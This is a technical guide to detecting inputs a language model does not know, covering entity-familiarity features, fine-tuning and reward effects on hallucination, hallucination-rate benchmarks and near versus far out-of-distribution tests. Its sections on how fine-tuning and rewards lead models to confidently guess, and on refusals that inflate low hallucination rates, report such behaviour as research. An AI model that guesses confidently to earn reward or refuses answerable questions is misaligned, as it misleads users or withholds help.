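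5. If each version wins on one set, or if nobody can say what users will send, keep both and average the standardised distances. With equal weights this needs no novel examples, and an operator who has some can use them to adjust the weights.

Using both the pretrained and fine-tuned representations requires an extra pass through the model for each input. With LoRA, it does not require storing a second full model, because the original weights are unchanged and switching off the added matrices restores the pretrained version. If the extra pass is impractical, an operator could instead train a small model on a frozen language model's activations, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) does. The small model learns how activations normally change from layer to layer on familiar text, and its training needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

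## Detecting that a question is about something the model does not know

"When was the player Wilson Brown born?" is an ordinary question about a basketball player who does not exist. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the same question about LeBron James to study what happens inside a language model when it reads a name it has no information about. Both questions are fluent, so both have low perplexity, and any score for the whole question mostly reflects their shared wording. An invented bacterial species name can also "look right" at a glance because real ones follow a rigid international format, according to Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*.

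Here the unfamiliar thing is an entity or a fact about it, and unfamiliarity is judged against the pretraining data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a question unlike the fine-tuning data tends to produce nonsense, while a question in the usual style about something missing from pretraining tends to produce a plausible falsehood, which is harder for a user to spot. An entity's name can also be familiar when the fact asked about is not, since a model may have read thousands of pages about a footballer and nothing about his grandmother.

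### How much people write about the entity

A model is more likely to know about an entity if people write about it a lot. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. The researchers drew facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used templates to turn them into questions, such as who directed a given film. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Counting mentions in the training text instead would have required matching names to entities across billions of tokens, even for models whose training text is public.

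Popularity predicted accuracy for almost every type of question. For the strongest version of GPT-3, the correlation between getting a question right and the logarithm of the subject's popularity was about 0.4. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters it was about 0.1, because a small model knows little even about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time and a model with 6 billion parameters was right 15% of the time. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but popularity is still easy to obtain as a signal because it needs no access to the model and is available before the model runs.

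Mallen and colleagues used a subject's popularity to decide when to retrieve a Wikipedia passage. Adding a passage to every question helped so much with obscure subjects that a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on them. But the passages sometimes misled large models on questions about popular subjects that they could have answered alone. Retrieving a passage only when popularity fell below a threshold improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

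Popularity describes the entity rather than the fact, so it can underestimate or overestimate what the model knows. When the question was which country something belongs to, accuracy was high at every level of popularity, apparently because the name often indicates the country. Overestimating is more dangerous. A famous person has many page views, but the model may not know the detail the user wants, and someone who became famous after the model's training ended will look popular too. An operator also has to work out which entity a user's question refers to, whereas PopQA supplies that link with each question.

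### Features that respond to known and unknown names

An operator who can read a model's hidden states can look for signs that the model recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such signs in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction, or feature, is active on only some inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name.

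The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about several attributes of each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Then they took the hidden state at the last token of the name and computed, for each feature,

separation = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active),

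and the reverse for features that mark known entities. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, which gives 0.75, but manages only 0.30 on songs. Its score is the lowest of its four values, so at most 0.30. Choosing features by their lowest value favours those that work for every type of entity.

The best features came from the middle layers. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

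To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them and observed its answers. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined to answer some of them.

- Adding the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states made it decline almost every question. It also declined to answer about a famous basketball player.
- Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often. For Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss, it now invented an answer.
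- Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-entity direction made it decline far less often.

Adding random features served as a baseline. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so the results show what the direction can do but not how much it matters in normal use. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training taught the model to use a signal it already had.

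Part of the mechanism is attention, which moves information between tokens. In later layers, certain attention heads retrieve attributes of the named entity, such as a player's team. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction made them attend less to a name, even a known one, and adding the known-entity direction made them attend more.

The signal only weakly affects what the model says about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" and similar questions, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering the features shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. A detector that reads the hidden state at the name can therefore find unfamiliarity that the model would not report if asked for its confidence.

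### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how internal features influence one another in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a related mechanism. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Features for known entities suppress this group. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates the known-entity features, so the model answers. A question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, leaves the default group active, and the model says it can't answer. When the researchers switched on the known-entity features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport.

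This arrangement explains why a half-known name is riskier than an unknown one. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall his papers, so it gave an answer that fit his field. An entity detector would miss this error because it would correctly classify the name as familiar.

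Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal that a chat model will get a particular question wrong. They compared the model's activity at the last token before the answer begins, between questions that it got right and questions that it got wrong. In an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. On a large collection of web text, this feature was most active on sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. The result excludes questions that the model declined, and it excludes basketball players entirely because the model declined almost all questions about them. The remaining questions, which the model did not refuse, are the harder part of the problem.

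### What fine-tuning teaches a model to do when it does not know

A model may have a usable internal signal that it does not know something and still not act on it. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some conjectures about why. Training on human ratings may reward any answer over none, and ordinary text contains few examples of people writing "I don't know". Kang and colleagues tested the more precise idea that, when a question is unfamiliar, a model falls back on whatever answers it learned to give for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning.

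Their argument starts from what fine-tuning rewards. On a familiar example, the model can lower its loss by using what it learned in pretraining. On an unfamiliar one it has nothing to connect the question to the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is one "blind guess" for all of them,

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

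where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the training signal for example i, and L is the loss. With ordinary supervised training, the minimum gives each answer the share it has among the unfamiliar examples.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To rank trivia questions by unfamiliarity, the researchers sampled 12 answers to each from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. This method requires knowing the right answers, so it is useful for studying the effect but not for detecting unfamiliar questions when the model is in use. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they used the probability that the pretrained model gave to the letter of the right answer.

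One model was fine-tuned on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. A second was fine-tuned on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

Suppose the right answers to a set of very unfamiliar questions are spread evenly over the four letters. The evenly trained model gives its top answer about 25% and is right 25% of the time, so it is calibrated. The other model gives its top answer 50% but is also right 25% of the time. This difference in confidence comes entirely from the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Confidence on such questions can be low, high or right by accident, and recalibrating on familiar questions doesn't change that.

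The same holds for a model trained to judge answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, in effect a learned confidence score. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 1, whether the test answers were right or wrong. When all the unfamiliar training examples were incorrect answers, predictions drifted towards 0.

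Fine-tuning can also give a model a useful fallback response to unfamiliar questions. The researchers trained a model on trivia, with the true answer as the label for familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It answered "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. They trained a second model on just as many "I don't know" labels, but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and its rate of declining did not depend on familiarity. Adding these labels at random therefore does not teach a model when to decline. A developer has to find the questions the pretrained model gets wrong and label those "I don't know". The first model could not have learned when to decline unless its hidden states carried some sign of unfamiliarity.

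With reinforcement learning, the fallback depends on the rewards. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and declining earns c, then answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies pa − (1 − p)b > c, or

p > (b + c)/(a + b).

In one experiment, a right answer scored 2, and both a wrong answer and a refusal scored −3. Guessing was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded (3 − 3)/5 = 0, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. In another experiment, a refusal scored 0, which raised the threshold to 3/5 = 0.6, and the model increasingly declined.

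### How often deployed models guess

Commercial models differ widely in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, run by a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at its maximum effort setting in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis also ranked it second of all models for factual knowledge, so it guesses often despite knowing a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%, the lowest rate of any model in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon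 is the new #1* (2026).

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score and the rate together allow a fuller comparison of three models. The last two columns, and the first figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of right and wrong answers |
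|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Argon and about eight times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts a wrong answer as −1 and a refusal as 0, so by the formula above a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is over 50%. On a test that counts only right answers, it should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, criticized such tests for giving developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

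A model's hallucination rate depends both on how well it can tell what it knows and on how sure it has to be before it answers, so a low rate alone doesn't show that it can detect questions it can't answer. For example, a model that would get half of all questions right could decline 96 out of every 100 at random. If it got two of the remaining four wrong, its rate would be 2/98, or 2%, which is lower than Argon's even though the model has no ability to tell what it knows. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis rankings listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, which probably reflects frequent refusals more than unusual self-knowledge.

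Argon can't be refusing at random and must be choosing to answer questions that it has a good chance of getting right, because it was right on about 96% of the questions it answered fully, while the highest accuracy of any model over all the questions was 68%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% could reflect either a weak sense of what it knows or a good one that its training does not reward it for using.

Argon's 4% also depends on the questions. It scored 15% on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so rates from different versions are not comparable. Google has since replaced Argon in the Gemini app with the newer Gemini 4 Neon, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (November 2026).

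An operator can test whether a model's refusals reflect gaps in its knowledge by asking each question twice, once with permission to decline and once requiring an answer. If the forced answers to the declined questions are right as often as the answers to the others, the refusals carry no information about what the model knows. If nearly all of them are wrong, the operator can treat each refusal as a sign that the model does not know the answer.

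## Testing against near and far novelty

Like a hallucination rate, an unfamiliarity detector's score depends on the test material. AUROC measures how well the detector separates familiar inputs from a chosen collection of novel ones. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) calls this choice subjective because what counts as novel depends on the task.

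The table gives AUROCs from their comparison of image detectors, which shows how much the choice matters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the sets of small photographs from the likelihood experiments, and SVHN contains images of house numbers.

| Detector | Reference CIFAR-100, novel CIFAR-10 | Reference CIFAR-10, novel CIFAR-100 | Reference CIFAR-10, novel SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 0.679 | 0.790 | 0.995 |
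| Maximum softmax probability | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.775 | 0.882 | 0.991 |
| Contrastive training | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

The Gram-matrix method checks whether a network's features occur in their usual combinations. It would tie for first if tested only on house numbers, well ahead of the softmax probability, but it did worse than the softmax probability in both tests on photographs of unseen classes.

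### What makes novelty near or far

Winkens and colleagues call novel inputs near when they are meaningfully similar to the reference data, and far when they are unrelated to it. A system that reads medical scans will often receive scans of patients with an unusual combination of diseases (near) and only rarely scans from a broken sensor (far). Yang and colleagues add a fine-grained category for subtle differences, such as those between medical conditions that look alike.

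Other researchers define "near" differently. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, who compared fine-tuned models with their base models, reserve it for unseen classes from the same source. Ren and colleagues call CNN articles near for their summariser trained on BBC articles because both are news, although the source has changed and there are no classes to leave out. These two kinds of "near" test can give different results, since pretrained RoBERTa was good at detecting a changed source but poor at detecting unseen classes.

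The crudest measures of nearness use only class labels. Novel inputs from the same labelled collection as the reference data usually count as near. The openness score, from research on image recognition, compares the number of classes in training with the number in testing. Winkens and colleagues object that it ignores how similar the classes are. If a detector is trained on ten kinds of animals, the score is the same whether the ten new classes are other animals or vehicles.

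For text, a builder can count shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words. Ren and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of n-grams,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

for n from 1 to 4, and took the geometric mean of the four values. "The bank raised rates" and "the bank cut rates" share three of five distinct words, so J is 0.6 for single words. They share one of five distinct pairs, so J is 0.2 for pairs.

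Winkens and colleagues measure nearness by how often a classifier confuses the two collections. They train five image classifiers on both collections together, with every class of both as a possible answer. Then they show the classifiers new images from the novel collection D and compute the confusion log probability,

CLP = log [ (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) ],

where k runs over the familiar classes and cₖ(x) is the average probability that the classifiers give to class k for image x. If four novel images put 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 of their probability on familiar classes, the average is 0.15 and the score is −1.9. Scores close to 0 mean near, and very negative scores mean far.

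With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the score ranged from −7.4 to −0.8 across the classes of CIFAR-100. The probability assigned to familiar classes therefore ranged from about 0.06% to about 45%, depending on the novel class. Leopards resemble the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, while oak trees and oranges resemble nothing in it, so a single AUROC for this pair of datasets averages near and far novelty. The researchers' contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart, raised the AUROC by 0.18 on CIFAR-100 images that scored above −5 and by less than 0.03 on images of house numbers.

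*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets the border between near and far at a score of −6.5, or a confusion probability of about 0.15%, though any such cut-off is a convention. The measure also requires labelled examples of the novel inputs, and a far score doesn't guarantee easy detection. Images of house numbers scored between −12.1 and −7.6, yet Glow gave them a higher likelihood than photographs.

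### News, forums and dialogue

Ren and colleagues tested their BBC summariser on two near collections and three far ones. The near ones are CNN and Daily Mail articles, and Newsroom, which draws on 38 major news publications. The far ones are personal stories from Reddit, forum discussions (ForumSum) and casual chat dialogues (SAMSum). The first row of the table gives each collection's n-gram overlap with the BBC training articles, and the other rows give AUROCs. For comparison, BBC articles held back from training had an overlap of 7.3%.

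| Score | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | ForumSum (far) | SAMSum (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N-gram overlap* | 6.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Input: nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Input: Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input: relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input: binary classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
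| Output: perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output: perplexity, ten runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Output: Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output: relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output: binary classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The binary classifier is a logistic regression trained to distinguish vectors of BBC articles from vectors of general web pages. The ten-run score is the average perplexity of ten summaries, each written with random parts of the network switched off, and takes ten times the computation.

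Every score in the table reaches at least 0.80 on the far collections, so a test on those alone would make even perplexity look usable. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the scores range from 0.424 to 0.997. The distance on inputs averages 0.982 over the three far collections and 0.725 over the two near ones.

How near a dataset is also depends on the detector. The CNN and Daily Mail articles have more n-gram overlap with the BBC's than Newsroom's do. They were harder to detect than Newsroom's with most scores, but easier with nearest neighbours and the binary classifier on inputs.

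The binary classifier has the best AUROC on both near collections, but its scores for near and far articles largely overlap. The relative distance gives the near collections scores between those of the BBC articles and the far collections. AUROC can't show whether a detector separates near from far, because it compares each novel collection only with the familiar one. If BBC articles score about 0, a detector that gives 3 to CNN articles and 8 to chat dialogues gets the same perfect AUROCs as one that gives 8 to both.

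The difference matters to an operator who is willing to summarise articles from other newspapers and wants to block only dialogues. Human raters scored summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles well above summaries of dialogues. To measure the difference, a builder can compute another AUROC, treating the near collection as familiar and the far collection as the class to detect.

### Legal text that looked familiar

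Ren and colleagues ran the same scores on a model that translates English into French. They fitted the reference Gaussian to 100,000 sentence pairs from the model's training data and tested it on nine collections. Overlap here is the share of a collection's distinct n-grams that also occur in the training data, averaged as before with a geometric mean over n from 1 to 4. The last three columns are AUROCs.

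| Test collection | Overlap | Output perplexity | Input distance | Input relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.7% | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |
| News discussions, development set | 5.1% | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.866 |
| News, 2014 | 4.9% | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 |
| News discussions, test set | 4.6% | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 |
| Medicine | 4.3% | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Computing | 4.0% | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
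| Koran | 2.8% | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Film subtitles | 2.8% | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5% | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 |

No score that Ren and colleagues tried did better than 0.511 on legal text. In that text, 48.8% of distinct words also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for sentences held out from the training data. They suggest that this overlap contributed to the failure. Their other results fit this explanation, since the relative distance generally did better where the overlap was smaller. The relative distance did even worse on legal text, at 0.269, when the background was web pages split into sentences.

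Legal text was closer to this translation model's training data than news was, even though law sounds like an unfamiliar subject for a general model. The model also translated legal text better than any other collection, so failing to flag it as unfamiliar did no harm. A builder who picks test sets by name can mistake familiar text for novel text, or the reverse. Counting each set's overlap with the training data takes minutes and can help catch these mistakes.

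### Requests that no class covers

CLINC150 is the standard test for assistants that sort requests into classes. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built it for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) because earlier datasets had a class for every request, so they couldn't be used to test whether a system recognises requests it can't handle. It has 22,500 requests for 150 purposes in 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

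Paid workers wrote all the requests in the same style. Some of the out-of-scope requests were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a request for one of the 150 classes and failed. Others came from prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests per prompt to keep the set varied. Holding out a few classes from training gives a narrower test, because the novel inputs then come from a handful of coherent groups. But writing good out-of-scope requests is slow. Only about 69% of those written to be out of scope actually were, so someone who knew all 150 classes had to check them.

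In 2019 a fine-tuned BERT with a confidence threshold classified 96.2% of in-scope requests correctly and caught 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With "out of scope" as an extra class, it caught 40.3% when trained on 100 examples of that class and 59.2% when trained on 250. Podolskiy and colleagues' distance-based detector and Claude both later did much better.

The difficulty of a test depends on the system being tested. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) examined 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and found that four were about banking and none were about credit cards. CLINC150 therefore mostly tests a banking assistant on far novelty, although the bank's customers are likely to produce near novelty by asking for banking services that the assistant doesn't offer.

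The researchers therefore built two tests of out-of-scope requests within a domain. In the first, they took CLINC150's 15 classes for each of two domains, banking and credit cards, and withheld five per domain that resemble the rest. The banking assistant, for example, is trained on "bill balance" and "pay bill" but not "bill due". In the second, they withheld 27 of the 77 classes in BANKING77, a larger set of bank customers' questions. The table gives results for RoBERTa with ten training examples per class and a threshold on its confidence. In the accuracy column, an in-scope request that the detector flags counts as an error.

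| Known classes | Out-of-scope requests | Accuracy on legitimate requests | Out-of-scope requests caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 | Same domain | 76.6% | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| Banking, 10 | Other domains | 89.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Credit cards, 10 | Same domain | 81.0% | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Credit cards, 10 | Other domains | 87.5% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| BANKING77, 50 | Same domain | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% |
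| BANKING77, 50 | Other domains | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% |

The last column exaggerates the gap because the two tests contain different numbers of out-of-scope requests. The banking test has 500 legitimate requests, 350 out-of-scope requests from the same domain and 1,000 from other domains, and flags are less often correct when there are fewer out-of-scope requests to catch. Even so, the figures imply that the banking detector wrongly flagged about 113 of the 500 legitimate requests in the same-domain test and about 46 in the other-domain test. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each kind of test, which a deployed assistant with a single threshold can't do.

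Shared words explain only part of the difficulty. When the researchers blanked out the five words that a withheld class most often shared with a known one, RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. Blanking left little more than "what day" and "my water" in one request about a water bill, yet RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-balance class with 0.84 confidence. More training data didn't solve the problem either, because it raised RoBERTa's confidence on the same-domain requests.

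Larger language models have a related weakness. According to *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), they got better at spotting out-of-scope requests when the prompt listed fewer known classes. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses a small classifier to shorten the list. If the classifier is unsure, it passes its top few classes to a language model, which picks one or answers "out of scope". The language model may then mislabel a legitimate request as out of scope because its true class isn't on the shortlist.

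The training data for that language model needs no out-of-scope requests. For each legitimate request, the researchers add a copy with a shortlist that omits the correct class, and label the copy "out of scope". A builder could use the same method to produce test cases for near novelty.

### No detector wins everywhere

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 19 detectors on eight text collections in *NLP-ADBench*. In each collection, they chose one class as the anomaly, such as entertainment in BBC news, and removed texts from it until it made up 3% to 6% of the total. They trained the detectors on 70% of the normal texts. Sixteen of the detectors apply one of eight general-purpose methods to embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from either BERT or an OpenAI model. The other three work on the text directly.

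The table gives AUROCs for the three detectors that came first on at least one collection. LUNAR compares a text with its nearest neighbours using a small neural network. ECOD checks for extreme values in each dimension of the embedding. DATE trains a transformer on normal text to detect replaced words.

| Collection | LUNAR, OpenAI embeddings | ECOD, OpenAI embeddings | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.923 | 0.764 | 0.812 |
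| BBC News | 0.973 | 0.722 | 0.903 |
| N24 News | 0.832 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| Emotion | 0.933 | 0.621 | 0.629 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 0.598 | 0.609 |
| Film reviews | 0.647 | 0.737 | 0.519 |
| Email spam | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.970 |
| Text-message spam | 0.719 | 0.432 | 0.940 |

LUNAR has a higher average score than DATE (0.863 against 0.766), but it scores 0.719 on text-message spam, where another detector scores 0.940. An operator who chose by average score would therefore pick LUNAR over a better spam detector. The paper's claim that embedding-based detectors consistently beat the others doesn't hold for spam.

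The paper's explanation of which method suits which data is only partly convincing. Text-message spam contains phone numbers, odd formatting and words like "Urgent!", which DATE detects. But the paper's measure of telltale words is highest for the Emotion collection, where LUNAR won easily, and low for email spam, where DATE won. The researchers ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might change some rankings.

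The labels also limit the results. In AG News, the anomaly is the "World" class, and one of the paper's examples of it is a report that US stocks should open slightly higher. AG News also has a business class, which counts as normal. A detector could therefore reasonably score this report as familiar and still be marked wrong.

*Text-ADBench* (2025), a later benchmark of the same kind, found that a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in such tables of results, so past results can predict how a detector will do on a new dataset. A builder could then test a few detectors on the new data and estimate how the rest would do, although the estimates become less reliable the less the new data resembles the old.

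### Building a test suite

Suppose a bank wants to test a detector for its support assistant.

1. **Familiar inputs.** Hold back legitimate requests that played no part in fitting the detector. Keep all the requests from one customer on the same side of the split, as Larson and colleagues did with their workers, so that near-copies don't make the test too easy.
2. **Near inputs.** Withhold several classes that resemble ones the assistant keeps. Add requests from people who know only roughly what it can do, and have someone who knows its scope check each one.
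3. **Far inputs.** Collect things that could really reach the assistant, such as recipe questions, pasted news articles and computer code. A score well below 1 here usually points to a serious fault, such as a backward ranking.
4. **Restyled inputs.** Rewrite familiar requests with typos, slang, regional words or the formality of a letter, without changing the right answer. Report the share that the detector flags next to the assistant's accuracy on them. If accuracy holds up, the flags are needless, like those on the Yelp reviews. If it falls, they are useful.
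5. **Measured nearness.** Compute the n-gram overlap of every set with the reference data, and if possible train a small text classifier to see which classes it confuses. Move any set that turns out to be in the wrong group, and keep lengths similar across groups.
6. **Separate rows.** Give each set its own AUROC, its own share of flagged inputs at the same threshold, and its size. With 100 novel and 1,000 familiar inputs, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so small gaps between detectors may be chance.

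The rows should never be averaged together, because the result depends on how many near and far sets the builder collected. Ren and colleagues' distance on inputs averages 0.879 over their two near and three far collections. Five more far collections at 0.98 would raise that to 0.93 with no change to the detector. An average can also hide a choice the operator needs to make, as with these two invented detectors.

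| Test group | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Far, AUROC | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Restyled requests flagged | 25% | 6% |

Detector A suits a bank whose customers write alike and often ask for services it doesn't offer. Detector B suits a bank that serves many regions and whose assistant is on a public web page, where people type anything.

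## Checking that a score measures unfamiliarity

Even with a good set of novel inputs, a detector's score may separate them from the reference data because they are longer, come from another website or mention a later year, rather than because they are novel. A score can also rank novel inputs as more familiar than the reference data, even though its features contain the information needed to rank them correctly. The checks below start with length, which takes only a token count, and end with repeating the test on other models.

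### Length

Saghir tested several detectors on Qwen3-0.6B. The novel inputs were toxic chatbot messages, hateful tweets, spam text messages and jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to break its rules. The reference data were texts labelled as harmless.

One detector adapts D²HScore, a published score for judging generated answers, to inputs. It combines how widely a text's token vectors scatter around their average with how far they move from one layer to the next. Another detector, Saghir's own distance score, describes each text by nine numbers, such as how much the hidden states change direction between layers, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the reference texts.

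To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts into ten bins by token count and drew equal numbers of familiar and novel texts from each bin. The matched AUROCs below are averages over five such draws. The second column gives the average length of the novel texts relative to the familiar ones, before matching.

| Novel inputs | Relative length | Adapted D²HScore, all texts | Adapted D²HScore, matched | Distance score, all texts | Distance score, matched | Texts kept |
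|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 2.29 | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 65% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 3.27 | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 | 43% |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 | 91% |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 30% |

Matching the texts for length removed nearly all of the adapted score's success on jailbreak prompts, as it did on spam. Both kinds of text were two to three times as long as the harmless ones, so a detector that only counted tokens would also have seemed to work before matching and failed after it. But matching raised the distance score on jailbreak prompts from 0.765 to 0.850.

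Matching kept only 30% of the texts in the spam test, because few ordinary messages are as long as typical spam. The 0.530 therefore applies only to the lengths that both kinds share. If an operator's spam really is longer, length is a legitimate clue, but counting tokens measures it with less computation.

A builder with enough data can instead report the AUROC separately for each range of lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector of invented content in model outputs. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length groups, so length can't explain the detector's success. It was 0.865 for the longest tenth of outputs, but there were only 31 of them.

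### Length bias in the grader

Some builders will follow Guérin and colleagues and test their score against wrong answers instead of novel inputs. Answer length can then distort both the score and the labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in scores that estimate whether an answer is wrong.

Longer answers tend to have lower total probability, which makes them look less certain, and many automatic graders also penalise them. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", one of nine words matches. The precision is 1/9, the recall is 1, and the F1 score is 0.2. Researchers often count anything below 0.3 or 0.5 as wrong, so this correct answer is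 marked wrong. Its uncertainty score is also high because it is long, so the AUROC rises although the score has detected no error.

Santilli and colleagues prove that random grading mistakes only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, while mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score can favour one method over another. They also compare eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, on four datasets and four models. Response length alone was competitive when the grader counted shared words or compared embeddings, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human raters.

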